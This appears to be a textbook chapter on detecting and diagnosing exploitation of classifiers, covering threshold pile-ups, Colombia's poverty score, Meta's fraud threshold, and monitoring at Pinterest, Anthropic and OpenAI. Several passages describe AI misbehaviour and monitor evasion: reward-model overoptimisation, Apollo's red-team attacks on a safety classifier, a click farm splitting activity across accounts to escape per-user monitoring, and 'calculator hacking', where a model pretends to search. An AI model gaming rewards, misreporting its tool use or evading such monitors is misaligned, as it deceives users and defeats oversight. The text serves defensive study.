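A seller who loses $300 in time and removed ads before he finds a gap, and then earns $3 per ad, recovers his loss after 100 ads. Sellers who copy him avoid the cost of the search. If the site usually closed such gaps after 50 ads, searching for them would lose money. Searching for scattered errors, like those of classifier A, isn't profitable.

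An experiment in Kenya shows that people do respond to gains and costs in this way. Several lenders there decide on loans by looking at how applicants use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, gave 1,557 people an app that recorded similar data. In some weeks, the researchers paid participants for a single behaviour, such as sending texts, to find out how easily they could change it. Their model assumes that the cost rises with the square of the change, which gives

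extra actions per week = payment per action ÷ cost parameter

In the study's 2026 appendix, the cost parameter is 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, with payments in US cents. Paying one cent per action would therefore produce about 29 more texts but only about two more calls.

The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if a scoring rule classified them as, for example, high earners, and showed the rule's formula to only some of them. Revealing the formula reduced the performance of a standard rule by 23%, but reduced the performance of a rule designed to account for the difficulty of manipulation by only 9.3%. These estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, and an earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), reported 17% and 6%. Because the researchers openly invited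 people to earn the reward, the experiment does not show how many real borrowers would try to change their classification.

Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a policymaker who retrains a standard rule each time people adapt to it, in a setting where manipulation matters a great deal. One retrained rule had an average squared error of 1.9 on its training data and 1,491 after people responded to it. For the next rule, the error rose from 0.25 to 4,215. Every new rule looked accurate on its training data, so the policymaker could not have found the problem by checking that data.

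### Scores piling up below a threshold

The first check is whether too many scores lie just below the threshold. Suppose that over three days the advertising site counts 1,200 ads with scores between 0.89 and 0.90, and 600 between 0.90 and 0.91. A smooth curve fitted to the counts further from the threshold predicts about 900 in each range.

If nobody is aiming for the threshold, each of these 1,800 ads is about equally likely to fall on either side. The number below it then has an average of 900 and a standard deviation of √(1,800 × ½ × ½), or about 21, so

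z = (1,200 − 900) ÷ 21.2 ≈ 14

A result 14 standard deviations from the average is practically impossible by chance. The 300 extra ads below the threshold match the 300 missing above it, as they would if sellers had moved 300 ads from above the threshold to below it.

The economist Justin McCrary published a formal version of this test in 2008. It sorts the scores into narrow bins and fits one smooth curve to the counts below the threshold and another to those above it. It then compares the heights of the two curves at the threshold:

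θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

Without a jump, θ is close to zero. If the curves reach heights of 600 and 1,200, θ is about −0.69. Newer versions of the test estimate the curves without first sorting the scores into bins.

The calculation of z assumes the ads are independent, but sellers often post many similar ads, which get similar scores. If the 1,800 ads came in batches of ten, with nearly identical scores within each batch, they would contain only as much information as 180 independent ads, and z would fall to 4.5. With batches of 100, z would be 1.4, which could easily arise by chance. The site should therefore count sellers as well as ads.

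### Innocent explanations

A real pile-up can also occur without exploitation, because the classifier may produce many scores of 0.89 on its own. The bank's fraud model has three yes-or-no features, so it can produce only eight different scores. On the advertising site, a popular template for phone ads might give thousands of ads the same score.

Deterrence can also produce a drop at the threshold. If counterfeiters whose ads would score above 0.9 leave the site, there are fewer ads above the threshold but no extra ones below it. If the smooth curve is unreliable, this is hard to distinguish from sellers moving their ads below the threshold. Perhaps there would have been 1,200 ads on each side, and half of those above have disappeared because their sellers left.

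Finally, sellers may have made their ads harmless. If the site refuses an ad for a genuine bag, the dealer might add a proof of purchase and try again. The new ad may score just under 0.9, but the site is right to pass it.

The site can distinguish these explanations with an earlier period, a second classifier, or a threshold that it moves at random:

| Explanation | Ads from before the threshold existed | Second classifier that decides nothing | Threshold of 0.88 for half the accounts |
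|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier produces many scores of 0.89 | Same pile-up | No pile-up at its own cut-off | Pile-up stays at 0.89 |
| Counterfeiters stay away | No drop | Fewer high scores | Drop moves to 0.88, with no excess below |
| Sellers make their ads harmless | No pile-up | Changed ads score low | Pile-up moves below 0.88 |
| Sellers exploit errors | No pile-up | Many changed ads still score high | Pile-up moves below 0.88 |

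For the first comparison, the site has to score the old ads with the current classifier, since another version might distribute scores differently. The second comparison works because nobody gains by getting past a classifier that has no effect on which ads stay up. But if both classifiers learned the same shortcut, exploited ads will score low on both and look harmless. For the third comparison, the site should assign thresholds to accounts rather than to individual ads, so that each seller can learn from consistent decisions. Sellers who exchange tips across the two groups will still make the difference between the groups harder to detect.

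Labelling ads is the most direct way to tell whether the extra ones are harmless or exploit the boundary. If all 300 extra ads are counterfeit and 12% of the other 900 are, labellers will find about 34% counterfeits among ads scoring between 0.89 and 0.90, compared with perhaps 12% between 0.87 and 0.88. About 100 labels from each range would be enough to detect this difference.

### Colombia's poverty score

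Colombia's system for choosing welfare recipients had a very visible pile-up. From 1994, municipal officials interviewed households for a Census of the Poor, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The formula was a written rule rather than a learned classifier, but it created the same incentive at the threshold.

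*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed about 18 million individual records. The government gave local officials the scoring formula some time after July 1997. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew in the following years. The 2011 published version describes this as corrupt behaviour that coincided with the formula's release.

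Camacho and Conover could make two of the comparisons in the table. In the years before the release, they found no clear jump at 47. They also calculated the score from separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain from a low score, and found a smooth distribution. The numbers of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed about the same, which suggests that the jump did not come from officials getting better at finding poor families.

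The jump was also larger in municipalities with closer mayoral elections, where mayors had more to gain from the votes they could win by making more families eligible. There was weaker evidence that the jump was smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations, which would make cheating riskier.

The density test would have missed some of the manipulation. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Since 31 is far below the threshold, these people did not add to the pile-up at 47. Camacho and Conover found them by looking for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers.

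This search identified around 415,000 people, although the number depends on how much repetition counts as suspicious. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. 91% of the interviews took place after 1997.

### When exploiters cannot see the score

Colombian officials had the formula and could calculate the score themselves, but someone who posts an ad usually learns only whether it stayed up. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops the assumption that people know the classifier and has them estimate it from examples they observe. Their estimates will differ, so people will end up at different distances from the real boundary instead of gathering just below it.

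Keeping the classifier secret doesn't prevent exploitation. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who studied a lender's approvals for several months and then took $30,000 in one day.

If people can't see the score, they tend to find regions where the classifier is badly wrong, and items there may score far below the threshold. In the February example, sellers of counterfeit watches posted 2,000 ads a day, all with scores below 0.3. The site has about 900,000 ads in that range, or an average of 30,000 for every 0.01. If the counterfeit ads are spread evenly, they add about 67 to each of these bins, where the count already varies randomly by about 173. No density test could detect them, and nothing unusual would appear at 0.9.

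A pile-up can still occur when people make small changes and stop at the first success. A pile-up is therefore a good reason to investigate, but its absence is only weak evidence that nobody is exploiting the classifier.

Meta's threshold for banning suspected scammers is a recent example of one that the people affected cannot see. In November 2025, Reuters reported that, according to internal documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud, and charged likely scammers below that level more to win an advertising auction. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes the article.

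The surcharge makes it less profitable to stay just below 95%. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. He also said the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach.

Reuters did not report how advertisers' scores were distributed, so its article is not evidence that they pile up just below 95%. Even a sharp drop at 95% among active advertisers would prove little, because Meta removes advertisers who score above that. To test for exploitation, Meta would have to use scores from before any bans, including those of advertisers it later removed.

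According to another of the documents, a small advertiser had to be flagged for promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it. Each flag may give the advertiser a chance to learn which ads Meta objects to, even without seeing a score.

### Growth, retries and shared patterns

The site can look for exploitation without using the score, by watching how slices grow, what sellers do after a refusal, and whether many accounts behave alike.

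A slice that people exploit grows faster than comparable slices. In February, ads for counterfeit watches with the brand only in the photograph rose from 90 a day to 2,000. A CUSUM on that slice would soon detect the rise. Greater demand for counterfeit watches could also have caused it, but then ads for counterfeit watches with the brand in the text should also have risen about 22-fold. If their number stayed the same or fell, the gap in the classifier is the more likely cause. The site has to estimate the number of ads in both slices from labelled samples.

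To study retries, the site can compare sellers whose ads were refused for scoring just above the 0.9 threshold with sellers whose ads scored just below it. The two groups' ads are very similar. Suppose 30% of the refused sellers post a nearly identical ad within an hour, while only 4% of the others do. The refusal probably caused most of the difference, unless sellers had already been aiming for the threshold.

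Honest sellers also try again, so the site needs labels for the versions that eventually pass. It can also check whether accounts get better at passing. If 15% of first ads stay up but 80% of tenth ads do, sellers may be learning. But accounts that keep failing often give up, which raises the success rate of those that remain even if nobody learns. The site should compare the first and tenth ads of the same accounts.

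Many accounts may also share one unusual pattern. Suppose 40 of the 5,000 accounts opened in a month post watches with the same combination of price, category and photo background. If one in 1,000 ordinary new accounts do this, the site would expect about five such accounts.

The 40 accounts may belong to one counterfeiter, to people who copied him, or to honest dealers who use the same software to write their ads. The site can label some of the ads and check whether the accounts share payment details. If an analyst noticed the combination only after looking through thousands of others, she should also test it on accounts opened the following month.

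Anthropic's Clio found a network of coordinated accounts by grouping conversations, although no single conversation broke the rules. More generally, when several AI agents each handle part of a harmful task, their combined records may reveal harm that no single agent's record does, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026).

### Summarising everything a user does

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A user who asks it to click a button on a website might be testing the site, or might be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single request may look the same in either case, and the difference may be clear only from hundreds of requests, for instance if they all lead to clicks on advertisements and none produces a test report.

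An ordinary classifier gives each interaction a score, and monitoring systems combine these scores into a violation rate for each user. A click farm made up of harmless-looking steps would have a violation rate near zero. Anthropic therefore added a system that reads a user's activity as a whole. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) described the system as early research.

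The system works in two stages. First, a language model summarises each interaction, including text and screenshots, in a few hundred tokens. The summary follows a fixed structure and covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions secret to make the summariser harder to attack.

In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. If a user had 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, the originals would total 30 million tokens, far more than the model could read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each would total 90,000.

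The report lists the different kinds of use, analyses possible harms, and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns the user's activity a level of harm, which the instructions define with examples, so that employees know which reports to read first. A reviewer who agrees that a report looks concerning then reads the cited interactions. They also read a random sample of others, because the model chose the cited ones to support its conclusion.

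The instructions also tell the model to flag clearly harmful activity that they do not list. This allowed the system to catch attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its list of harms did not explicitly cover. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms might have missed these attempts.

To check the first stage, Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% as at least mostly accurate and 98% as at least mostly complete. At that rate, a report based on 300 summaries would include about 12 with more serious inaccuracies. These errors may not matter for a click farm, where hundreds of summaries support the same conclusion, but they could matter if the harm depends on one or two interactions.

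The reports are harder to evaluate because their conclusions are broader. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable and say they compared the harm levels with reviewers' judgements, but they give no precision or recall figures. The reviewers also start from the reports, so they may miss harmful users whose reports look harmless. To estimate how many such users there are, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of users the system did not flag.

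Apart from tests of the safeguards, the most harmful use Anthropic found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Claude also regularly refused requests that broke the rules. These results come from the first months of a new product, and Sumers and colleagues expected new kinds of misuse as the model's abilities improved.

Clio looks for patterns across many users, while hierarchical summarisation examines individual users in more depth. If a click farm used 300 accounts for one request each, hierarchical summarisation would produce 300 unremarkable reports, unless Anthropic grouped the summaries by something other than the account.

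### Exploitation by training

The inputs a classifier gets wrong can become more common even if no one is trying to exploit its errors. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a learned program that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

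The advertising site would have this problem if it offered sellers a writing assistant trained to produce ads that the classifier scores as harmless. The assistant might learn to leave out brand names, because ads without them score low. The share of its ads that the classifier flags could fall from 5% to 0.5%, while the share that labellers judge to be counterfeit offers rises from 4% to 9%. Anyone who looked only at the classifier's scores would conclude that the assistant had improved.

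*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect in a controlled setting. Human judgements are expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained proxy reward models to imitate the gold model, then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

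One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the researchers described the improvement in the gold score as

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are fitted constants. The distance d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this method is about ln(n) − (n − 1) ÷ n. The gold score peaks at d = α ÷ (2β). The proxy score eventually grows roughly in proportion to d.

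With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, and a proxy score equal to d, the results would be:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

Choosing by the proxy also improves the gold score when there are up to about 1,400 answers to choose from. Beyond that, the chosen answers score higher on the proxy but lower on the gold standard. In the experiment, α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the peak in the gold score for different sizes.

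The gold score falls when stronger optimisation reaches a region where the proxy systematically scores answers too high. Scattered errors would not necessarily cause such a decline. If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and unrelated to an answer's quality, choosing the highest-scoring answer would still favour better answers, only less efficiently.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the range in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. It notes that other researchers have also found the true reward rising and then falling in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It criticises earlier work for often taking the proxy as given, without examining how far a model can move from its starting point with the available preference data.

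Developers can test for overoptimisation by having people, or a separately trained model, judge a random sample of outputs at regular intervals. The warning sign is a proxy score that rises while the independent score falls. This test stays reliable only if developers don't train on the independent score or repeatedly use it to choose between versions, because they would then start to exploit its errors too.

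This test is easier to interpret than the tests on sellers, because developers can keep a copy of the model from before the training. They can give both versions the same prompts and compare the answers, so a change in what users ask for can't explain the difference. The advertising site can't do this with its sellers, because it can't go back and test them as they were before they discovered the gap.

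## Confirming an alarm and finding its cause

Retraining the classifier or moving its threshold affects thousands of ads a day, so the advertising site should find the cause of an alarm before making either change. Sometimes the measurement is wrong and the classifier needs no repair.

### From an alarm to a finding

Pinterest has published the procedure it follows when its estimate of prevalence jumps. Its system compares weekly averages and can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% of a policy's usual level. When a larger change alerts the employee on call, Dobi and colleagues check the labels behind it before accepting that it is real.

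Suppose the advertising site samples its passed ads by score, and its estimate of missed counterfeits rises from about 900 to about 1,900 in a day. An analyst first checks the data pipeline. She compares the number of ads in the log with the number sellers posted, and looks for routes that supplied more or fewer ads than usual. If ads from a new upload tool entered the log that day, the two estimates cover different populations of ads. Pinterest makes this check easy by storing each day's sampled items with their weights and labels, along with the versions of the labelling model, its instructions and the policy.

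Next, she asks the labellers to judge the same sample again. The ads haven't changed, so any difference in the result comes from the labelling. If a model does the labelling, the second run exposes random variation in its answers but not its systematic mistakes, which it will repeat. Running the previous version of the model on the same ads shows whether an update caused the jump.

She then looks for a few heavily weighted ads that drive the estimate. On the advertising site, a counterfeit found among ads scoring below 0.3 stands for 517 missed ones, so finding two is enough to raise the estimate from 900 to 1,900. Pinterest's system flags such days automatically and sends the most influential items to policy experts. If the advertising site's experts decide both ads are harmless, the estimate returns to 900 and the alarm ends.

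Suppose they confirm that both ads are for counterfeit watches, and neither ad names a brand in its text. Finding two could still be chance. Even with only 90 counterfeits in that score range, the sample would contain two or more on about 1.3% of days, or about five days a year.

The analyst therefore draws a fresh sample from the suspected slice. The classifier passes 10,000 watch ads a day with no brand in the text. In less than a day, one reviewer labels 400 of these ads from the following week and finds 80 counterfeits, or 20%, which suggests that the classifier misses between about 1,600 and 2,400 a day. The two original ads should not count towards the result, because they are the reason she chose this slice.

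If the labels are wrong instead, Pinterest remeasures the labelling model's error rates, corrects the estimate, and recalculates the figures for the affected days.

### Why sudden rises are suspect

Dobi and colleagues are especially wary of upward jumps in rare categories, because labelling errors can raise a small rate far more easily than they can lower it. Suppose 0.1% of passed ads are counterfeit, and the labelling model has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The measured rate is 0.09% from true positives plus 0.01% from false positives, or 0.1%, which happens to match the true rate.

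An update that makes the model misclassify one more harmless ad in 2,000 as counterfeit would raise the measured rate from 0.1% to 0.15%. The model's recall would have to fall from 90% to 40% to halve the measured rate. The site would probably notice that drop when it tested the model on known counterfeits, but it could easily overlook the extra false positives.

At Pinterest, experts usually find that content the model wrongly labels as violating comes close to violating the policy, so a rise in the figure caused by false positives may still mean that users are seeing more unpleasant content. Pinterest still counts these labels as errors, because the figure is supposed to measure violations of the written policy.

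A fall is worth checking too, even if labelling errors are a less likely explanation. If sellers find a trick that fools both the classifier and the labelling model, the site will catch fewer counterfeits and count fewer misses.

### Five causes and the traces they leave

Once the site has confirmed a rise, the analyst can narrow down its cause with a sample of ads from before the rise. She asks the labellers to judge these ads again, runs the same ads through today's classifier, and compares the new judgements and classifier results with those on record.

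| Cause | Old ads labelled again | Old ads scored again | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed mix of traffic | Same labels | Same scores | Slices grow or shrink, but their miss rates stay the same |
| Labeller error | Labels differ, and experts prefer the old ones | Same scores | The rise begins when the labelling model or team changes |
| Changed classifier or upstream model | Same labels | Scores differ | The rise begins with an update, often in several slices |
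| Changed policy | Labels differ, and experts prefer the new ones | Same scores | The differences concern items that the new wording covers |
| Exploitation | Same labels | Same scores | A slice that the classifier handles badly grows, partly through sellers it has refused |

To detect a change in an upstream model, she has to start from the original text and photographs, because stored embeddings would give the old scores even if the embedding model has since changed. Pinterest makes a similar comparison whenever it updates the risk scores that guide its sampling. It calculates prevalence with the old and new scores and expects the two estimates to agree within their margins of error.

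Labeller error doesn't always show up on old ads. An unchanged labelling model may misjudge a new kind of ad, such as a joke format that looks like an offer. The old sample gets the same labels as before, so only experts who read the new ads can find the mistake.

A policy change can make misses jump overnight. If the site extends its ban to perfumes "inspired by" a famous brand, thousands of ads that the classifier had correctly passed become misses. The classifier needs retraining, even though nobody has found a new way to evade it. To keep the figures comparable, the site can relabel older samples under the new policy, as Pinterest does from time to time.

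An alarm can have several causes at once. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, daily movements come less from sampling error than from borderline labelling decisions and changes in the topics people post about. Labelling more items doesn't help much then.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, automate part of this search. Their method first checks whether any subgroup has suffered an unacceptably large loss of performance, and whether the items have changed or their relation to the correct answers has. If it finds such a subgroup, it tests whether a change in particular variables can explain the loss. Singh and colleagues argue that earlier methods either explained a change in the average or identified the affected group without explaining how the loss arose. In their experiments on real data, the results helped identify targeted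 repairs that reduced the loss.

### A miss rate that rises while no slice gets worse

A change in the mix of offers is easy to mistake for a worse classifier. Suppose sellers post 10,000 counterfeit offers a day in both January and March, but more of the March offers are in Polish, a language the classifier handles badly. The classifier would then make more errors in March even if it handled each language as well as before.

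| Language | Offers in January | Missed | Offers in March | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 7,000 | 700 (10%) |
| Polish | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 3,000 | 1,200 (40%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,300 (13%) | 10,000 | 1,900 (19%) |

The overall miss rate rises from 13% to 19%, although the classifier is exactly as good at each language as before. The analyst can split any such change into two parts:

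change in miss rate = Σ (new share − old share) × old miss rate + Σ new share × (new miss rate − old miss rate)

Both sums run over the slices. The first measures the effect of the change in mix, which here is −20% × 10% + 20% × 40%, or 6 percentage points. The second measures changes within the slices and is zero here.

If the site had meanwhile improved the classifier so that it missed only 30% of the Polish offers, the overall rate would still have risen, to 16%. Somebody who looked only at the total might have reversed the improvement. But the site can't dismiss the alarm, because 600 more counterfeits a day are getting through than in January. It needs better Polish training data, and going back to an older version of the classifier wouldn't help.

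The result of this calculation depends on how finely the analyst divides the ads. If she sorted them only by product, the classifier would seem to have got worse at watches when watch ads without a brand in the text became more common. If she also splits the watch ads by whether their text names the brand, she may find that the miss rate in each group is unchanged and only the groups' shares have changed.

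The mix of ads can also change because sellers have discovered the classifier's weakness. If the site has simply become popular in Poland, honest Polish ads should have increased along with the counterfeits, and many of the accounts should be new. If sellers are exploiting the classifier, honest Polish ads may not have increased, and many of the counterfeits will come from accounts whose English ads the site had removed.

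### Experts read the cases

The site now knows that it misses about 2,000 counterfeit watches a day, but not what the ads have in common or how much harm they do. To find out, experts again read individual ads, this time drawn at random from a slice where the site knows errors are common, instead of the ads users happen to report.

The experts might read 50 of the 80 counterfeits and notice that the photographs show the logo in close-up and the text includes the phrase "you know the brand". They should also read some genuine watch ads from the same slice and some counterfeits that the classifier caught. If honest dealers use the same phrase, it can't explain the errors. The experts can then write down what they believe the missed ads share, and a colleague can test this description on ads that none of them has seen.

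Reading the cases also shows how serious the errors are, so the site can fix a group of errors involving fake heart medicine before an equally large group involving fake watch straps.

Pinterest's experts study violating items that draw many views and appear in the sample several days in a row, and sort them into three kinds. If the policy is ambiguous, Pinterest clarifies it and rewrites the labelling model's instructions. If the item is an emerging threat, Pinterest refers it to the people responsible for enforcement. If the labelling model was simply wrong, Pinterest adds the item to the examples used to test and improve the model.

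### Checking that a repair works

Suppose the site retrains its classifier on the 80 counterfeit watches. The new version will probably recognise those 80, but this is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the classifier may have memorised details such as the sellers' backgrounds. The site needs to test it on a held-out set of other counterfeit watches, which the people making the repair never see. If they keep revising the repair after it fails on this set, they gradually fit the classifier to the set and will eventually need a new set.

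In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research retested auto mode's classifier on attacks it had held back. The pilot's attacks covered data leaks, threats to safety and a broad range of other failures. Across the shared and held-back attacks combined, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

On the held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch 60 of the 120 but miss about 18 of the other 880, so the losses would cancel almost a third of the gain. A team that tested only the earlier misses would not have noticed the losses.

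Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic's post also doesn't report whether the strengthened classifier blocks more harmless actions.

A repair can also make the classifier worse on items unrelated to the error. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) tested a repair on a classifier that distinguishes five kinds of bear, including toy bears, in photographs. It recognised only half of the white, sitting teddy bears in the test pictures, so they trained it further on 20 other pictures of such bears and measured its accuracy again.

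| Pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Weak slices that overlap with these, such as other white bears | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Weak slices that do not overlap | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The overlapping slices improved slightly, which suggests that some of their errors had the same cause. The other slices got worse, probably because the program adapted too closely to the 20 new pictures. If the repaired slice made up 2% of all pictures, the overlapping slices 28% and the rest 70%, overall accuracy would have fallen by about 1.3 percentage points.

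This was a small experiment on one slice, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many pictures the slice contained. They had better results when they repaired many weak slices together. Adding about 500 pictures from those slices raised accuracy on a separate test set from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random pictures raised it to 81.7%.

The advertising site also has to check for new false positives on ordinary traffic. Suppose the retrained classifier catches 1,800 of the 2,000 counterfeit watches but also flags 5% of the 8,000 genuine watches in the same slice, wrongly removing 400 ads a day. If it also flags an additional 1 in 1,000 of the site's roughly 980,000 other harmless ads, it wrongly removes about 980 more, so a test on watches alone would miss most of the wrongful removals.

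### Replaying recorded traffic before a release

The site can look for such side effects before it releases the new version by running it on recorded ads. OpenAI has tried a similar method, which it calls Deployment Simulation, on language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it to forecast how often a new model would misbehave.

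The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, after removing details that identified the users. To simulate a release, they cut off conversations with the previous model after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave once released. After the release, they applied the same checks to real conversations.

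They compared the forecasts with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which covers only forbidden content and uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases and the standard test in 7. Three of the standard test's six failures concerned extremism, where it found no violations by either model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard test in 16.

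Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before its release. They revised the forecasts after the release, once they had improved the simulation but before they looked at the results.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

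The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. To find out why such errors occurred, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The users' messages and the model now matched the real ones, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

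The study measured the behaviour of models that write answers, but much of its method also applies to classifiers. The advertising site can start with the same check by replaying yesterday's ads through its current classifier and comparing the results with the logged decisions. If they differ, the replay is not faithful. For example, it may calculate the age of a seller's account as of today instead of the day the seller posted the ad.

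The site can then run the old and new versions on the same day's ads and label only the ads they classify differently. In the watch example, the new version flags 3,180 ads that the old one passed, of which 1,800 are counterfeit and 1,380 harmless. Suppose it also passes 300 ads that the old one flagged, 200 of them counterfeit. The new version would then miss 1,600 fewer counterfeits a day but wrongly remove 1,280 more harmless ads. Labelling all 3,480 of these ads would take about seven reviewer days, and labelling a random tenth would take less than one. The comparison doesn't measure how many counterfeits both versions miss, so the site still needs its random sample of passed ads.

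Replaying is simpler in one respect for a classifier, because the ad it judges is already finished. A language model's reply affects what the user writes next, and the researchers simulated only one reply per conversation. The accuracy of both kinds of replay depends on how closely the recorded traffic resembles later traffic. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

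For the advertising site, the main difficulty is that sellers wrote the recorded ads while the old classifier was running. A replay can show that the new version catches 1,800 of yesterday's ads for counterfeit watches, but it can't show what the sellers will post once those ads start to disappear. The site should therefore draw fresh samples of the watch ads that the classifier passes for several weeks after the release, and also check whether other slices where the classifier is weak are growing.
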